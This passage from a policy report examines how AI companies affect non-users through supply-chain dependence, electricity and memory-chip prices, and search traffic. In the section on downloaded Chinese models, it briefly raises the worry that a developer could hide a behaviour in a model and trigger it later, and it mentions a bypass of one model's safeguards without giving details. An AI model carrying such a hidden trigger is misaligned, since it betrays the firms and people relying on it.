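The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee put questions of this kind to three American companies that use Chinese AI models. One of them, Airbnb, runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), these models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that they run on the machines of a service provider in the United States.

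Suppose a guest finds that the heating doesn't work in a flat she rented through Airbnb. An AI assistant answers her complaint. Later, an Airbnb employee reads a machine-written summary of the case and decides whether to refund her.

| Who | What they decide | What the guest can notice | How she can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, the model developer | How to train the model, and the terms for new versions | Nothing | She has no dealings with Alibaba |
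| The service provider | Whether the machines are running | Only a breakdown | She has no dealings with the provider |
| Airbnb, the software company | Which version to run, how to customise it and what the assistant may do | That a machine seems to have replied, but probably not that one wrote the summary | Ask for a person, complain, or book elsewhere next time |
| The host, who lets the flat | Whether to repair the heating or offer money back | The decision itself | Argue, or leave a bad review |

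The guest's best option is to complain to Airbnb, but she can only complain about what she notices. If the summary leaves out the heating, she sees only the refusal. An error in 1% of the summaries would affect 2,500 cases and calls a day, and few of those affected would learn the reason.

Many chains are longer. Anysphere, another of the three companies, makes Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code. A bank whose programmers use Cursor may not know which model wrote a given piece of its software, and the bank's customers are even less likely to find out.

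Public documents are a poor guide to chains like these. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. A download like this involves no deal to announce, so a map based on news of deals can easily leave it out.

### When a supplier fails

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and most of the 1.3 million passengers it said were affected had probably never heard of CrowdStrike.

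On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted the company's cloud region in northern Virginia for about 15 hours. The tracking site Downdetector received more than 17 million reports of trouble with services including Snapchat and Ring doorbells. The outage also prevented some customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain from logging in.

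Neither failure began with an AI model, but AI companies are now the same kind of supplier. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at overlapping times on 3 September 2026. Grok was down for about three and a half hours. Its developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic was probably one of them, since in May it had agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*, 2026). But Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

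*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) counts over 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. These complaints came from people who use ChatGPT. They would not include someone whose question to a shop went unanswered because the shop's AI assistant was down, and nobody seems to have counted such people.

These outages were accidental, so they are evidence of dependence rather than influence. A supplier whose mistake can ground an airline could also ground one deliberately, but it would soon lose its customers and face legal action.

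### When a government orders a shutdown

Late on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the weaknesses in the demonstration it had seen were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Amazon's cloud service also revoked access in every region, ActuIA reports.

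The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models.

This is close to what Farrell and Newman described, a state using its authority over a hub to cut off people abroad. One government did this with a single order, but the practical damage is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported that the shutdown halted government and private projects worldwide. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only on 9 June, and its older models kept working. Few organisations can have come to depend on it in three days. The same order would have done far more harm if hospitals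 or benefits offices had used the model for two years, which helps to explain why foreign governments took it so seriously. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a step towards the "practical normalisation" of cutting off foreign services.

Private suppliers can have similar power over a model developer. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, reserved the right to take back the computing capacity at Colossus 1 if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) points out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. On Pettit's theory, Anthropic is exposed to Musk's discretion even if he never uses this right. However, Anthropic also gets computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing Colossus 1 would hurt the company but not stop it.

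### Keeping a second supplier

Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* lists 22 incidents in the year to 3 September 2026, with about 22.5 hours of downtime, or 0.26% of the year. If two suppliers each had that much downtime and their failures were unrelated, both would be down at once for about three and a half minutes a year. That would rise to more than two hours if a tenth of their downtime had a common cause.

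Several AI developers may fail at once because they share a cloud company, or because customers who leave one developer overload the next. If three equal developers serve a market and two of them fail, the third faces three times its usual demand if all their customers switch to it. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* mentions speculation that users of Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it on 3 September, though the routing error OpenAI described could explain the problem without a surge in users.

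A second contract also helps only if the customer's software works with both models. Companies write instructions and tests to suit one model, and another may respond differently. A large bank can pay engineers to keep both versions working, but a small housing charity probably can't, and its applicants have to wait when the system fails. Even an organisation that could afford a backup may not buy one if, as with the benefits office, a failure would mostly harm other people.

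Long contracts can make it harder to spread risk across suppliers. Cen and colleagues list OpenAI's October 2025 commitment to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. OpenAI can still buy from other cloud providers, but it can't easily get out of this commitment.

### What influence the maker of a downloaded model keeps

Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can switch off the version of Qwen that Airbnb runs today. If the service provider failed, Airbnb could move its copy to other machines. The order to Anthropic would not have affected a firm that relied on a downloaded model in June 2026.

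The chairmen of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, argue that Chinese developers still have some influence, because a company that adopts a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. They are right, but most of that influence is fixed when the model is downloaded. Airbnb can change its copy through further training, but Alibaba can't adjust that copy in response to events. A developer would have continuing influence if it had hidden a behaviour in the model that it could trigger later, and the chairmen warn that ordinary tests may not detect everything that sets Chinese models apart.

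A model's maker is likely to regain influence over a customer who wants a better version, as Airbnb probably will once its competitors adopt newer models. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. DoorDash estimates that it would need six months to replace one model in a larger system.

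But DoorDash has also deployed 25 families of Chinese models and has downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. With so many options, it doesn't depend much on any one developer. It could still depend on the Chinese government, because an export restriction might affect all six at once. The chairmen say that no American open-weight model yet offers the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. If they are right, the Chinese government has more influence over DoorDash than Alibaba does.

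Garbarino and Moolenaar compare these models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect models to be harder to trace, because companies can rename them and build them into other products. That worry is reasonable, but by their own account, replacing a model can take months, whereas replacing the equipment took years. Unlike network equipment, a downloaded model also doesn't need its maker for repairs and updates.

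The chairmen are Republicans who want the country to develop American alternatives. They chose the three companies as illustrations, so their report can't show how common such use is. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who call the inquiry political and predict higher costs for American companies and consumers. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The companies' figures are more useful than either side's conclusions because they show how long at least one replacement would take.

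An Airbnb guest has some protection, since no foreign developer can suddenly withdraw the model that handles her complaint. But if researchers found a serious flaw in one version of Qwen, they couldn't warn everyone affected, because nobody has a list of the products that contain it. The chairmen want the government to find out which models companies are running. If companies also had to record the original model behind each renamed copy, a regulator could trace a flaw to the firms that use it and make them tell their customers.

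## Price studies: electricity bills and memory chips

AI companies also affect non-users through the electricity and memory chips they buy. Economists have studied the effect on electricity prices closely, but their findings look contradictory. One study finds that data centres slightly lowered household rates, while the independent monitor of the largest American power market blames them for billions of dollars in extra costs. There is more agreement that AI has raised memory chip prices, but less evidence about how much of the increase it caused.

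### How a data centre can raise or lower a bill

Power plants and lines cost about the same however much electricity they deliver. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review partly funded by Google's charitable arm, explains how American states have traditionally set rates. A state commission lets a utility collect enough to cover its operating expenses and earn a fixed return on its equipment. The more electricity the utility sells, the less it has to charge per kilowatt-hour to cover the cost of that equipment.

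Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Its plants and lines cost $800 million a year, and fuel costs 4 cents a kilowatt-hour, or $400 million. It has to charge 12 cents on average. A data centre then buys another 1 billion kilowatt-hours.

- If the existing plants and lines can serve the data centre, the average falls to 11.3 cents.
- If the utility has to spend another $80 million a year on equipment, the average stays at 12 cents.
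- If it has to spend another $200 million a year, the average rises to 13.1 cents.

The average falls whenever the extra power, including any new equipment, costs less than 12 cents to supply. The commission can also make the data centre pay for the new equipment, and then other customers gain even in the last case.

Many states now leave power generation to competing companies, which sell through regional auctions. The most expensive plant that the region needs sets the price, and every plant receives it. Suppose a region needs 100 units of power and the most expensive plant it uses has an asking price of $100 a unit, so customers pay $10,000. Then a data centre needs one more unit, and the next plant's asking price is $150. The data centre pays $150, but everyone else now pays $15,000 for the same power. The extra $5,000 goes to plants that already existed. High prices are supposed to attract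 investors, who build more plants and bring the price down again, but this works only if they can build.

### What a capacity auction buys

PJM, the regional grid operator, holds separate auctions for capacity, in which power plant owners promise to keep their plants available for a year starting in June. They receive a daily payment for each megawatt (enough for several hundred homes), whether or not the plants run. Customers can also be paid for promising to use less electricity when the grid is short. To decide how much capacity to buy, PJM forecasts the year's highest demand and adds a reserve, aiming for a shortage on no more than about one day in ten years.

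PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results of past auctions:

| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt per day | Price times capacity bought |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50.00 | $3.9 billion |
| 2023 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion |
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

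The last three prices would have been higher without a cap, which grew out of an agreement between PJM and the governor of Pennsylvania. PJM estimates that the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap, according to Utility Dive. Even at the capped price, PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its target. It will therefore have thinner reserves if a heatwave or cold spell coincides with breakdowns, though the shortfall doesn't mean there will be blackouts in 2028.

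The price was eleven times its 2024 level, yet new plants and upgrades supplied only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts that PJM bought. *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, gives several reasons. Equipment for gas plants is scarce and expensive, and permits take a long time. A developer also has to finance a plant over decades, while the auction fixes its payment for only one year. The developer can't be sure that the data centres in the forecast will appear, or that PJM will keep the same rules.

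### Evidence from average rates

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that 10% more data-centre capacity in a state lowered its average residential rates by about 0.4%. Their data cover 48 states from 2015 to 2024, a period in which companies added 21.3 gigawatts of capacity.

Simply comparing states could mislead, because companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Data centres would then seem to lower prices even if they had no effect. Watten and colleagues needed something that influenced where companies built but didn't affect electricity prices in any other way. They chose the length of the interstate highways in each state under a national plan of 1947. Fibre-optic cables usually follow these highways, and data centres need fibre. The estimate takes two steps:

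1. Predict each state's data-centre capacity from the length of its planned highways, its population, its economic output and its residential electricity sales.
2. Estimate how the money that utilities collect from households changes with the predicted capacity, holding sales and the other factors constant.

If households buy the same amount of electricity and utilities collect less money for it, the average price must have fallen.

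Economists call the highway plan an instrument, and it is a fairly weak one. Its F statistic in the first step was 7.8, and economists usually want a value above 10, which indicates that the instrument predicts well. Watten and colleagues therefore used a test that remains valid with weak instruments, and it still ruled out an increase in rates. The size of the fall is much less certain. They estimate that doubling capacity lowered rates by between 1.4% and 12.1%.

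The result also depends on using the highway plan as an instrument. When the researchers instead compared each state with its own past, the effect was less than a tenth as large, and year-to-year changes showed no effect. The plan never changes, so it can only help explain differences between states. A state with long highways might have cheap power for unrelated reasons, such as nearby coal or gas, and the controls for region, population and output may not account for all of them.

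Watten and colleagues calculate that data centres lowered the average customer's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024, but they do this by applying their estimate for the whole decade to those years. Their separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 has a stronger first step but is half as large, which would make the fall about 3%. The study is good evidence that data centres had not raised average rates much by 2024, and weaker evidence that they had lowered them. Virginia fits this reading, because data centres use over 20% of its electricity but its rates rose by about as much as the average state's.

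Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from electric utilities. Utilities earn a return on what they build, so they gain from growing demand and public support for it. But the electricity data are public, so critics can check that part of the work. Watten and colleagues also warn that supply shortages could reverse their result. Gas turbines have long waiting lists, transformers are hard to get, and tariffs have made solar panels more expensive. If utilities build for data centres that never open, their other customers may have to pay for the idle equipment.

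### Evidence from household bills

Rutgers' *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) describes a study by Kiran Garimella and collaborators of the electricity bills that households reported to the Census Bureau. It covers 22,834 local areas in 24 states from 2014 to 2024, and 2,277 data centres. In a first comparison, bills were $2.09 a month higher in areas with a data centre, a difference that was only borderline statistically significant. The average bill was about $164. Among areas with similar bills beforehand, the difference shrank to $0.90, which was small enough to be due to chance.

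Comparing neighbourhoods can miss a data centre's effect on bills, because a utility usually charges the same rates throughout its territory. If a data centre added $5 a month to every bill in the territory, comparing homes next door with homes fifty miles away would show no difference. Garimella therefore also compared whole utility territories. The estimated effect was an increase of $0.35 a month if each utility counted equally, and a decrease of $2.00 if utilities with more households counted for more. Neither estimate was statistically different from zero.

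Garimella doesn't conclude that data centres are harmless. Most data centres in the study predate the AI boom and are much smaller than the ones now planned. Bills also respond slowly, since a utility has to build a line and then win permission to charge for it. Some of the local estimates turned positive four or five years after a data centre opened, though few data centres had been open that long.

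### Evidence from the capacity auctions

Joseph Bowring runs Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets. He attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction to data centres, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four, Utility Dive reports. His firm calculates what each auction would have cost without data centres in the demand forecast, and treats the difference as their effect. Most of the difference, like the $5,000 in the example above, comes from higher payments to plants that PJM would have paid anyway.

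Much of this money pays for data centres that don't exist yet. According to Utility Dive, the firm traced $6.5 billion of the previous auction's cost to data centres, including about $6.2 billion to ones that companies had not yet built but might open in time.

The calculation changes only the forecast. If nobody had expected data centres, owners would probably have closed some old plants and the price would have risen a little anyway, so the estimate probably overstates the effect somewhat. The price cap lowers the estimate, because without it data centres would have added more to the price.

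Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) offer a rival explanation in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*. They argue that PJM underestimates how much its existing plants can supply by about 4 gigawatts, partly because it ignores how much better gas turbines run in cold air. They estimate that this error cost $6.7 billion for the year beginning in June 2025. Bowring's firm attributes about $9.3 billion of the same auction to data centres. Together the two figures come to $16 billion, more than the $14.7 billion cost of the whole auction.

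They can both be right, because supply was so tight that either removing the data centres or counting PJM's plants properly would have sharply lowered the price and so reduced household bills. Neither figure is therefore a share of the blame. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Boswall and colleagues write for SemiAnalysis, which sells clients its own model of the grid, and Bowring wants PJM to adopt an auction that his firm designed.

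### Why the estimates differ

| | Watten and colleagues | Rutgers | PJM's market monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2015 to 2024 | 2014 to 2024 | June 2025 to May 2029 |
| Area | 48 states | 24 states | PJM |
| Measure | Average residential rates | Household bills | Payments for capacity |
| Estimated effect of data centres | Rates 0.4% lower for 10% more capacity | Small and not statistically significant | $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion |

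The monitor's estimate covers a later period than the two studies of rates and bills. The first of the four expensive auctions took effect in June 2025, five months after the data in those studies end. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that average US residential electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 but rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. In New Jersey, average bills rose 17% to 20% that year, which Lahvis and colleagues attribute partly to the capacity auctions.

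The methods also differ in which costs they can detect. A data centre in Virginia can raise the price of capacity in New Jersey, so a comparison between two states or two utilities in the same market largely misses an increase that both pay. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighbouring states, but their instrument worked so badly in that test that the result is almost uninformative.

Capacity is only one part of an electricity bill. According to Utility Dive, it made up about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, compared with 60% for the electricity itself and 22% for long-distance transmission. Wholesale costs rose by $23.5 billion that year, and capacity accounted for about a third of the increase. Households also pay for local wires, and data centres may lower that part of the bill by sharing the cost.

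Bowring argues that data centres have also pushed up energy and transmission costs, which his capacity figures don't include. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an estimate that utilities in seven PJM states charged their customers $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects that connect data centres. But they also report that many of the largest price increases elsewhere had other causes. Wildfire costs account for about 17% of what California's utilities collect, and repairs after the storms of early 2024 cost a typical customer of Maine's largest utility about $20 a month.

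Data centres probably did little harm to average household bills before 2025 but have probably raised them in PJM since then. Customers elsewhere may still be benefiting if their utility has spare capacity. Nobody has yet published a study of retail bills in 2025 and 2026 as careful as the studies that end in 2024.

### The cost per resident

About 67 million people live in PJM's region. Dividing $6.3 billion among them gives $94 each for the year starting in June 2028, or almost $8 a month. This assumes that residents eventually pay the whole cost, including the part that shops and factories add to their prices.

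The increase on their own electricity bills would be smaller. If households use 40% of the region's power and pay for capacity in proportion, the cost is about $38 a year per resident, or $94 for a household of two and a half people, by coincidence the same figure as before. Both estimates are probably too high, because data centres pay some of the charges themselves. PJM also notes that customers will pay less than $16.4 billion at the auction price, since some utilities rely on their own plants or long-term contracts.

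The retired woman in West Virginia may pay less than someone in New Jersey because her state's utilities still own power plants. Lahvis and colleagues describe New Jersey's customers as fully exposed to PJM's prices. They can switch electricity suppliers, but the new supplier has to buy capacity in the same market. An extra $8 a month is an annoyance for most households, but it is more serious for the roughly 24% of US households that, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues, could not pay an electricity bill in full in 2024.

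No single company could undo the increase, nearly all of which comes from the industry as a whole. If one had cancelled a 1-gigawatt campus before the latest auction, PJM would still have been almost 6 gigawatts short, and the price would probably have stayed at the cap. A company can still avoid adding to the problem by building its own power supply or agreeing to shut down its computers when the grid is short of power.

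### A pledge and a purchase of last resort

On 4 March 2026, seven technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centres' demand for energy and infrastructure. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep this promise under PJM's current rules.

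In the example of the 101st unit, the data centre paid the full $150 for its power, and everyone else still paid $5,000 more. A company can therefore pay its own bill in full and still raise its neighbours' bills. To protect them, it has to bring enough new supply to keep the price unchanged, or stay out of the market where they buy.

Bowring's firm proposes to separate the two groups. Data centres would arrange their own new power supply, or buy it through a special auction under 15-year contracts. Only new plants could sell in that auction, so existing plants wouldn't collect a higher price just because data centres had arrived. If a data centre never opened, households would no longer pay for the capacity PJM had bought for it.

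PJM instead planned a one-time "backstop" purchase to fill its shortfall. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports PJM's view that the plan would succeed only if states protected their residents from the costs. Boswall and colleagues objected that PJM would sign contracts running to 2043 before any data-centre company had agreed to pay. If those companies built elsewhere or found their own power, households could have to pay instead.

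The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale power markets, later approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. PJM then postponed the purchase (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). In October it filed an amended plan, with a target date of 1 March 2027, and said that it intended large users such as data centres to bear the cost (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026).

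Meanwhile, much of the shortfall may have disappeared. Utilities lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, and analysts at the bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts instead of 6,800 (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The July auction had used the older, higher forecasts, and customers will pay its price from 2028. In November, Bowring's firm and the states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next regular auction, due in December, until it had taken data centres out of the forecast, and warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

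An individual company also has some influence over forecasts. If a developer asks several utilities for power while it decides where to build, the same data centre can be counted in several forecasts. Households then pay a price that reflects the expected demand, even if the developer never uses the power. A large deposit that the developer loses if it withdraws would discourage such requests.

### Special tariffs

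States can't redesign PJM's auctions, but they control retail rates. Oregon requires utilities to charge data centres a different rate from other industries, and Delaware has paused new connections above 25 megawatts while it writes a special tariff. Kansas and Michigan have sought commitments such as minimum bills or long contracts.

Suppose a utility spends $40 million on a substation for one data centre and expects to recover $1 million each year for 40 years. If the data centre closes after five years, other customers owe the remaining $35 million. A contract with a 15-year minimum bill would reduce this to $25 million, and if the data centre paid the full $40 million in advance, they would owe nothing. But a company may respond to a demanding tariff by building its data centre in another state in PJM. The first state then loses the tax revenue, and its customers still pay the higher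 capacity price.

Good tariffs could even leave other customers better off. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite a study of utilities in four states, including Virginia, in which a typical 100-megawatt data centre paid $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. But they also cite a report on utilities that attract data centres with discounts in confidential contracts. Consumer advocates often can't see these contracts, so they can't tell whether other customers make up the difference. Publishing the price and the estimated cost of service would settle many of these arguments at little expense.

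### From server orders to phone prices

Phones and computers use two main types of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a device is using, and NAND flash keeps files even when the power is off. AI servers need far more memory than phones do, and many of their processors use stacks of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory.

*Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, describes how AI companies' orders affected the supply of memory for phones. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. They earn more from memory for AI servers, such as high-bandwidth memory, so they moved factory space and investment towards it. Silicon wafers used for high-bandwidth memory can't also be used for phone memory. In December 2025, IDC expected DRAM supply to grow by 16% in 2026, which is slow for this industry and much slower than demand.

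Phone makers buy memory under contracts that they renegotiate regularly, so the shortage soon raised their costs. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) estimates that memory costs have risen about 350% since the previous year. Costs rose by 50% to 100% a quarter at first, then by a little over 10% in the third quarter of 2026.

IDC's earlier analysis put memory at 15% to 20% of the cost of a mid-range phone's parts, and 10% to 15% of an expensive phone's. If a mid-range phone has $200 of parts, including $35 of memory, a 350% increase in the price of memory raises the memory cost to about $158 and the total cost of parts by 61%. For an expensive phone in which memory was 12.5% of the cost, the total rises by 44%.

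Shop prices don't have to rise by this much. Some phone makers had long-term supply agreements, while others may have accepted lower profits or put less memory in their new phones. The price of a phone also covers software, marketing and the shop's costs, none of which depend on memory.

Higher prices still put off many buyers. In the third quarter of 2026, phone shipments fell by 22% from a year earlier, or about 72 million, to 255.3 million. This was the steepest year-on-year fall IDC has recorded in any quarter. Such effects are hard to predict. In December 2025, for example, the worse of IDC's two pessimistic scenarios was a 5.2% fall over the whole of 2026.

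Many people kept their old phones, which costs them little until the phone breaks or stops getting security updates. Someone buying a first smartphone has no old one to keep. IDC expected the largest increases for cheap phones, because their makers have thin profit margins and can absorb little of the higher costs. Transsion, the largest seller of smartphones in Africa, is one of the most exposed companies. The shortage may therefore do most harm to people who were about to go online for the first time, few of whom are likely to have used a chatbot.

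Computers need even more memory than phones. In late 2025, Lenovo, Dell, HP, Acer and ASUS warned customers to expect price increases of 15% to 20%. A school or clinic that has to replace its computers can't wait as easily as someone whose phone still works.

### Other explanations for dearer phones

Phone prices rose while shipments fell, which is what happens when phones become more expensive to make. If people had merely lost interest in new phones, makers would have cut prices to sell them, so weak demand can't be the main reason for the fall in shipments.

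The effect of memory prices is harder to separate from that of other costs. IDC reports that other important components have also become more expensive, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Phone sellers built up stocks in late 2025 before prices rose, which probably moved some shipments out of 2026. Some makers have since increased production because they expect parts to become even scarcer, which adds to current demand for memory.

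The memory makers also contributed to the shortage by cutting production during a glut in 2023, which left them with less capacity when AI demand surged. They profit from the shortage, and US prosecutors fined Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) in 2005 for fixing DRAM prices, so it is reasonable to ask whether the companies are holding back supply today. But the large orders for AI servers are real, and each company has a good reason to fill them even without colluding.

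If memory is the main problem, phone companies with a secure supply of it should have done better than the rest. Apple and Samsung had a secure supply, and they gained market share while Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo lost it. This supports the memory explanation, but the test is rough because Apple and Samsung also sell more phones to wealthy customers, who are less likely to put off a purchase when prices rise. A better test would compare similar phones at the same price from makers with and without long-term contracts for memory.

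### Whether one buyer can move the price

In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, which would supply memory for OpenAI's data-centre programme, Stargate. The companies set a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which press reports put at about 40% of world production. A buyer that actually took that much could move the price by itself, and someone buying a phone in Lagos would then pay more because of one company's choice.

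But the target comes from a letter of intent rather than an order, so OpenAI may have bought far less memory than it hoped to use. The announcement could still have raised prices by encouraging other companies to order early. However, memory prices had started rising before October, and IDC names Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon as the buyers behind the demand for high-bandwidth memory. It would therefore be wrong to blame OpenAI for the whole increase on the basis of one announcement.

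A smaller buyer's effect on the price depends on how much more other buyers would purchase as the price fell. Suppose an AI company that buys 5% of the world's memory cancels all its orders, and factories keep producing as before. If other buyers purchase 2% more for each 1% fall in price, the price falls by 2.5%. If they purchase only 0.5% more, it falls by 10%. Even after the 10% fall, a chip that had gone from $10 to $45 would cost about $40.

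Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have more power over phone prices than any of these buyers, because each decides how much of its factory space to use for phone memory. Phone memory is less profitable, so none of them has much reason to favor it, and no regulator sets memory prices as a state commission sets electricity rates. Relief will probably have to come from new factories or a fall in AI spending, and IDC doesn't expect the phone market to recover before 2028.

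## Experiments and traffic studies: news publishers, social media and job applicants

Electricity and memory prices change for many reasons at once, so economists struggle to isolate the effect of AI, let alone that of one company. Experimenters can avoid much of this difficulty because they decide what each participant sees or is offered. The cleanest measurement of harm to people who don't use a product comes from such an experiment, though it studied social media, not AI.

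### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked US college students how much they valued TikTok and Instagram. People often answer such questions carelessly, so the researchers attached real money to the answers:

1. A student states the smallest payment for which she would turn off her account for four weeks.
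2. The researchers later draw a dollar amount at random.
3. If the amount is at least as large as her answer, they offer it to her in return for turning off the account. If it is smaller, she gets no offer.

Her answer affects whether she gets an offer but not how large it is, so she does best by answering honestly. If access is worth $50 to her and she asks for $80, she misses an offer of $60 that she would have liked. If she asks for $30, she may give up her account for $40.

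The researchers then asked the student for her price for quitting if they were also asking other participants at her university to quit. Finally, they asked what she would pay, or need to receive, for all of the participants to quit, including her. Their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives the averages for more than 1,000 students.

| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
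|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same amount, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

The average TikTok user is therefore $24 worse off than if everyone quit, and quitting alone would leave her another $55 worse off. Being the only student without TikTok would leave her $79 worse off than if nobody had it, compared with $53 for Instagram. These users face the same dilemma as the renters, but the dollar amounts come from real people's answers.

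Actual non-users gave similar answers. About 83% of students without TikTok, and 56% of those without Instagram, would pay something for the others to quit. The average amount was $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of an earlier version of the paper.

A non-user might also pay because she disapproves of TikTok or worries about her friends, and the method can't separate these motives from harm to herself. The answers are also not fully consistent, since about 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to quit for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps users would like a shared break more than a permanent ban. Some of the researchers have founded a company that helps groups take such breaks, which gives them an interest in the result.

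Only 5% of the students would prefer a world without a maps app, which suggests a limit to how far the finding applies to AI. Among Instagram users who wished the app didn't exist, 76% said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out, but people miss little when a friend looks up a route. Many uses of AI are like looking up a route, so a trap is more likely where people use AI to compete for the same flat or job. The dollar figures don't apply to those cases, but the same method could be used to study them. A university could ask students how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month of coursework, and how much they would pay for the whole class to give it up.

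Bursztyn and colleagues also point out that a company can increase demand for its product by making life worse for people who don't use it. TikTok, for example, hides comments on videos from people without accounts. A shop that answered customers' AI agents immediately but left callers on hold would pressure customers in the same way. A single company could reverse either decision, so this would be company influence and not just an effect of the technology.

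### Clicks with and without an AI answer

Google introduced AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries on its search pages, in the United States in May 2024. Publishers complain that people read the summary and never visit the sites it draws on.

The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

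Overviews appear more often for long queries and questions, so the searches themselves might explain the gap. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not click on anything, with or without an overview. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the wording of each query and each person's habits, but they do not claim that overviews caused it. They collected the search pages in April, so some people who searched in March may have seen a different page.

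Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a randomised experiment for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension. For a random group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual. These two groups made 70,132 searches over two weeks, and more than 95% of participants either noticed no change or weren't sure.

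| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that trigger an overview: clicks to other sites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that trigger an overview: share without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| Other searches: clicks to other sites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
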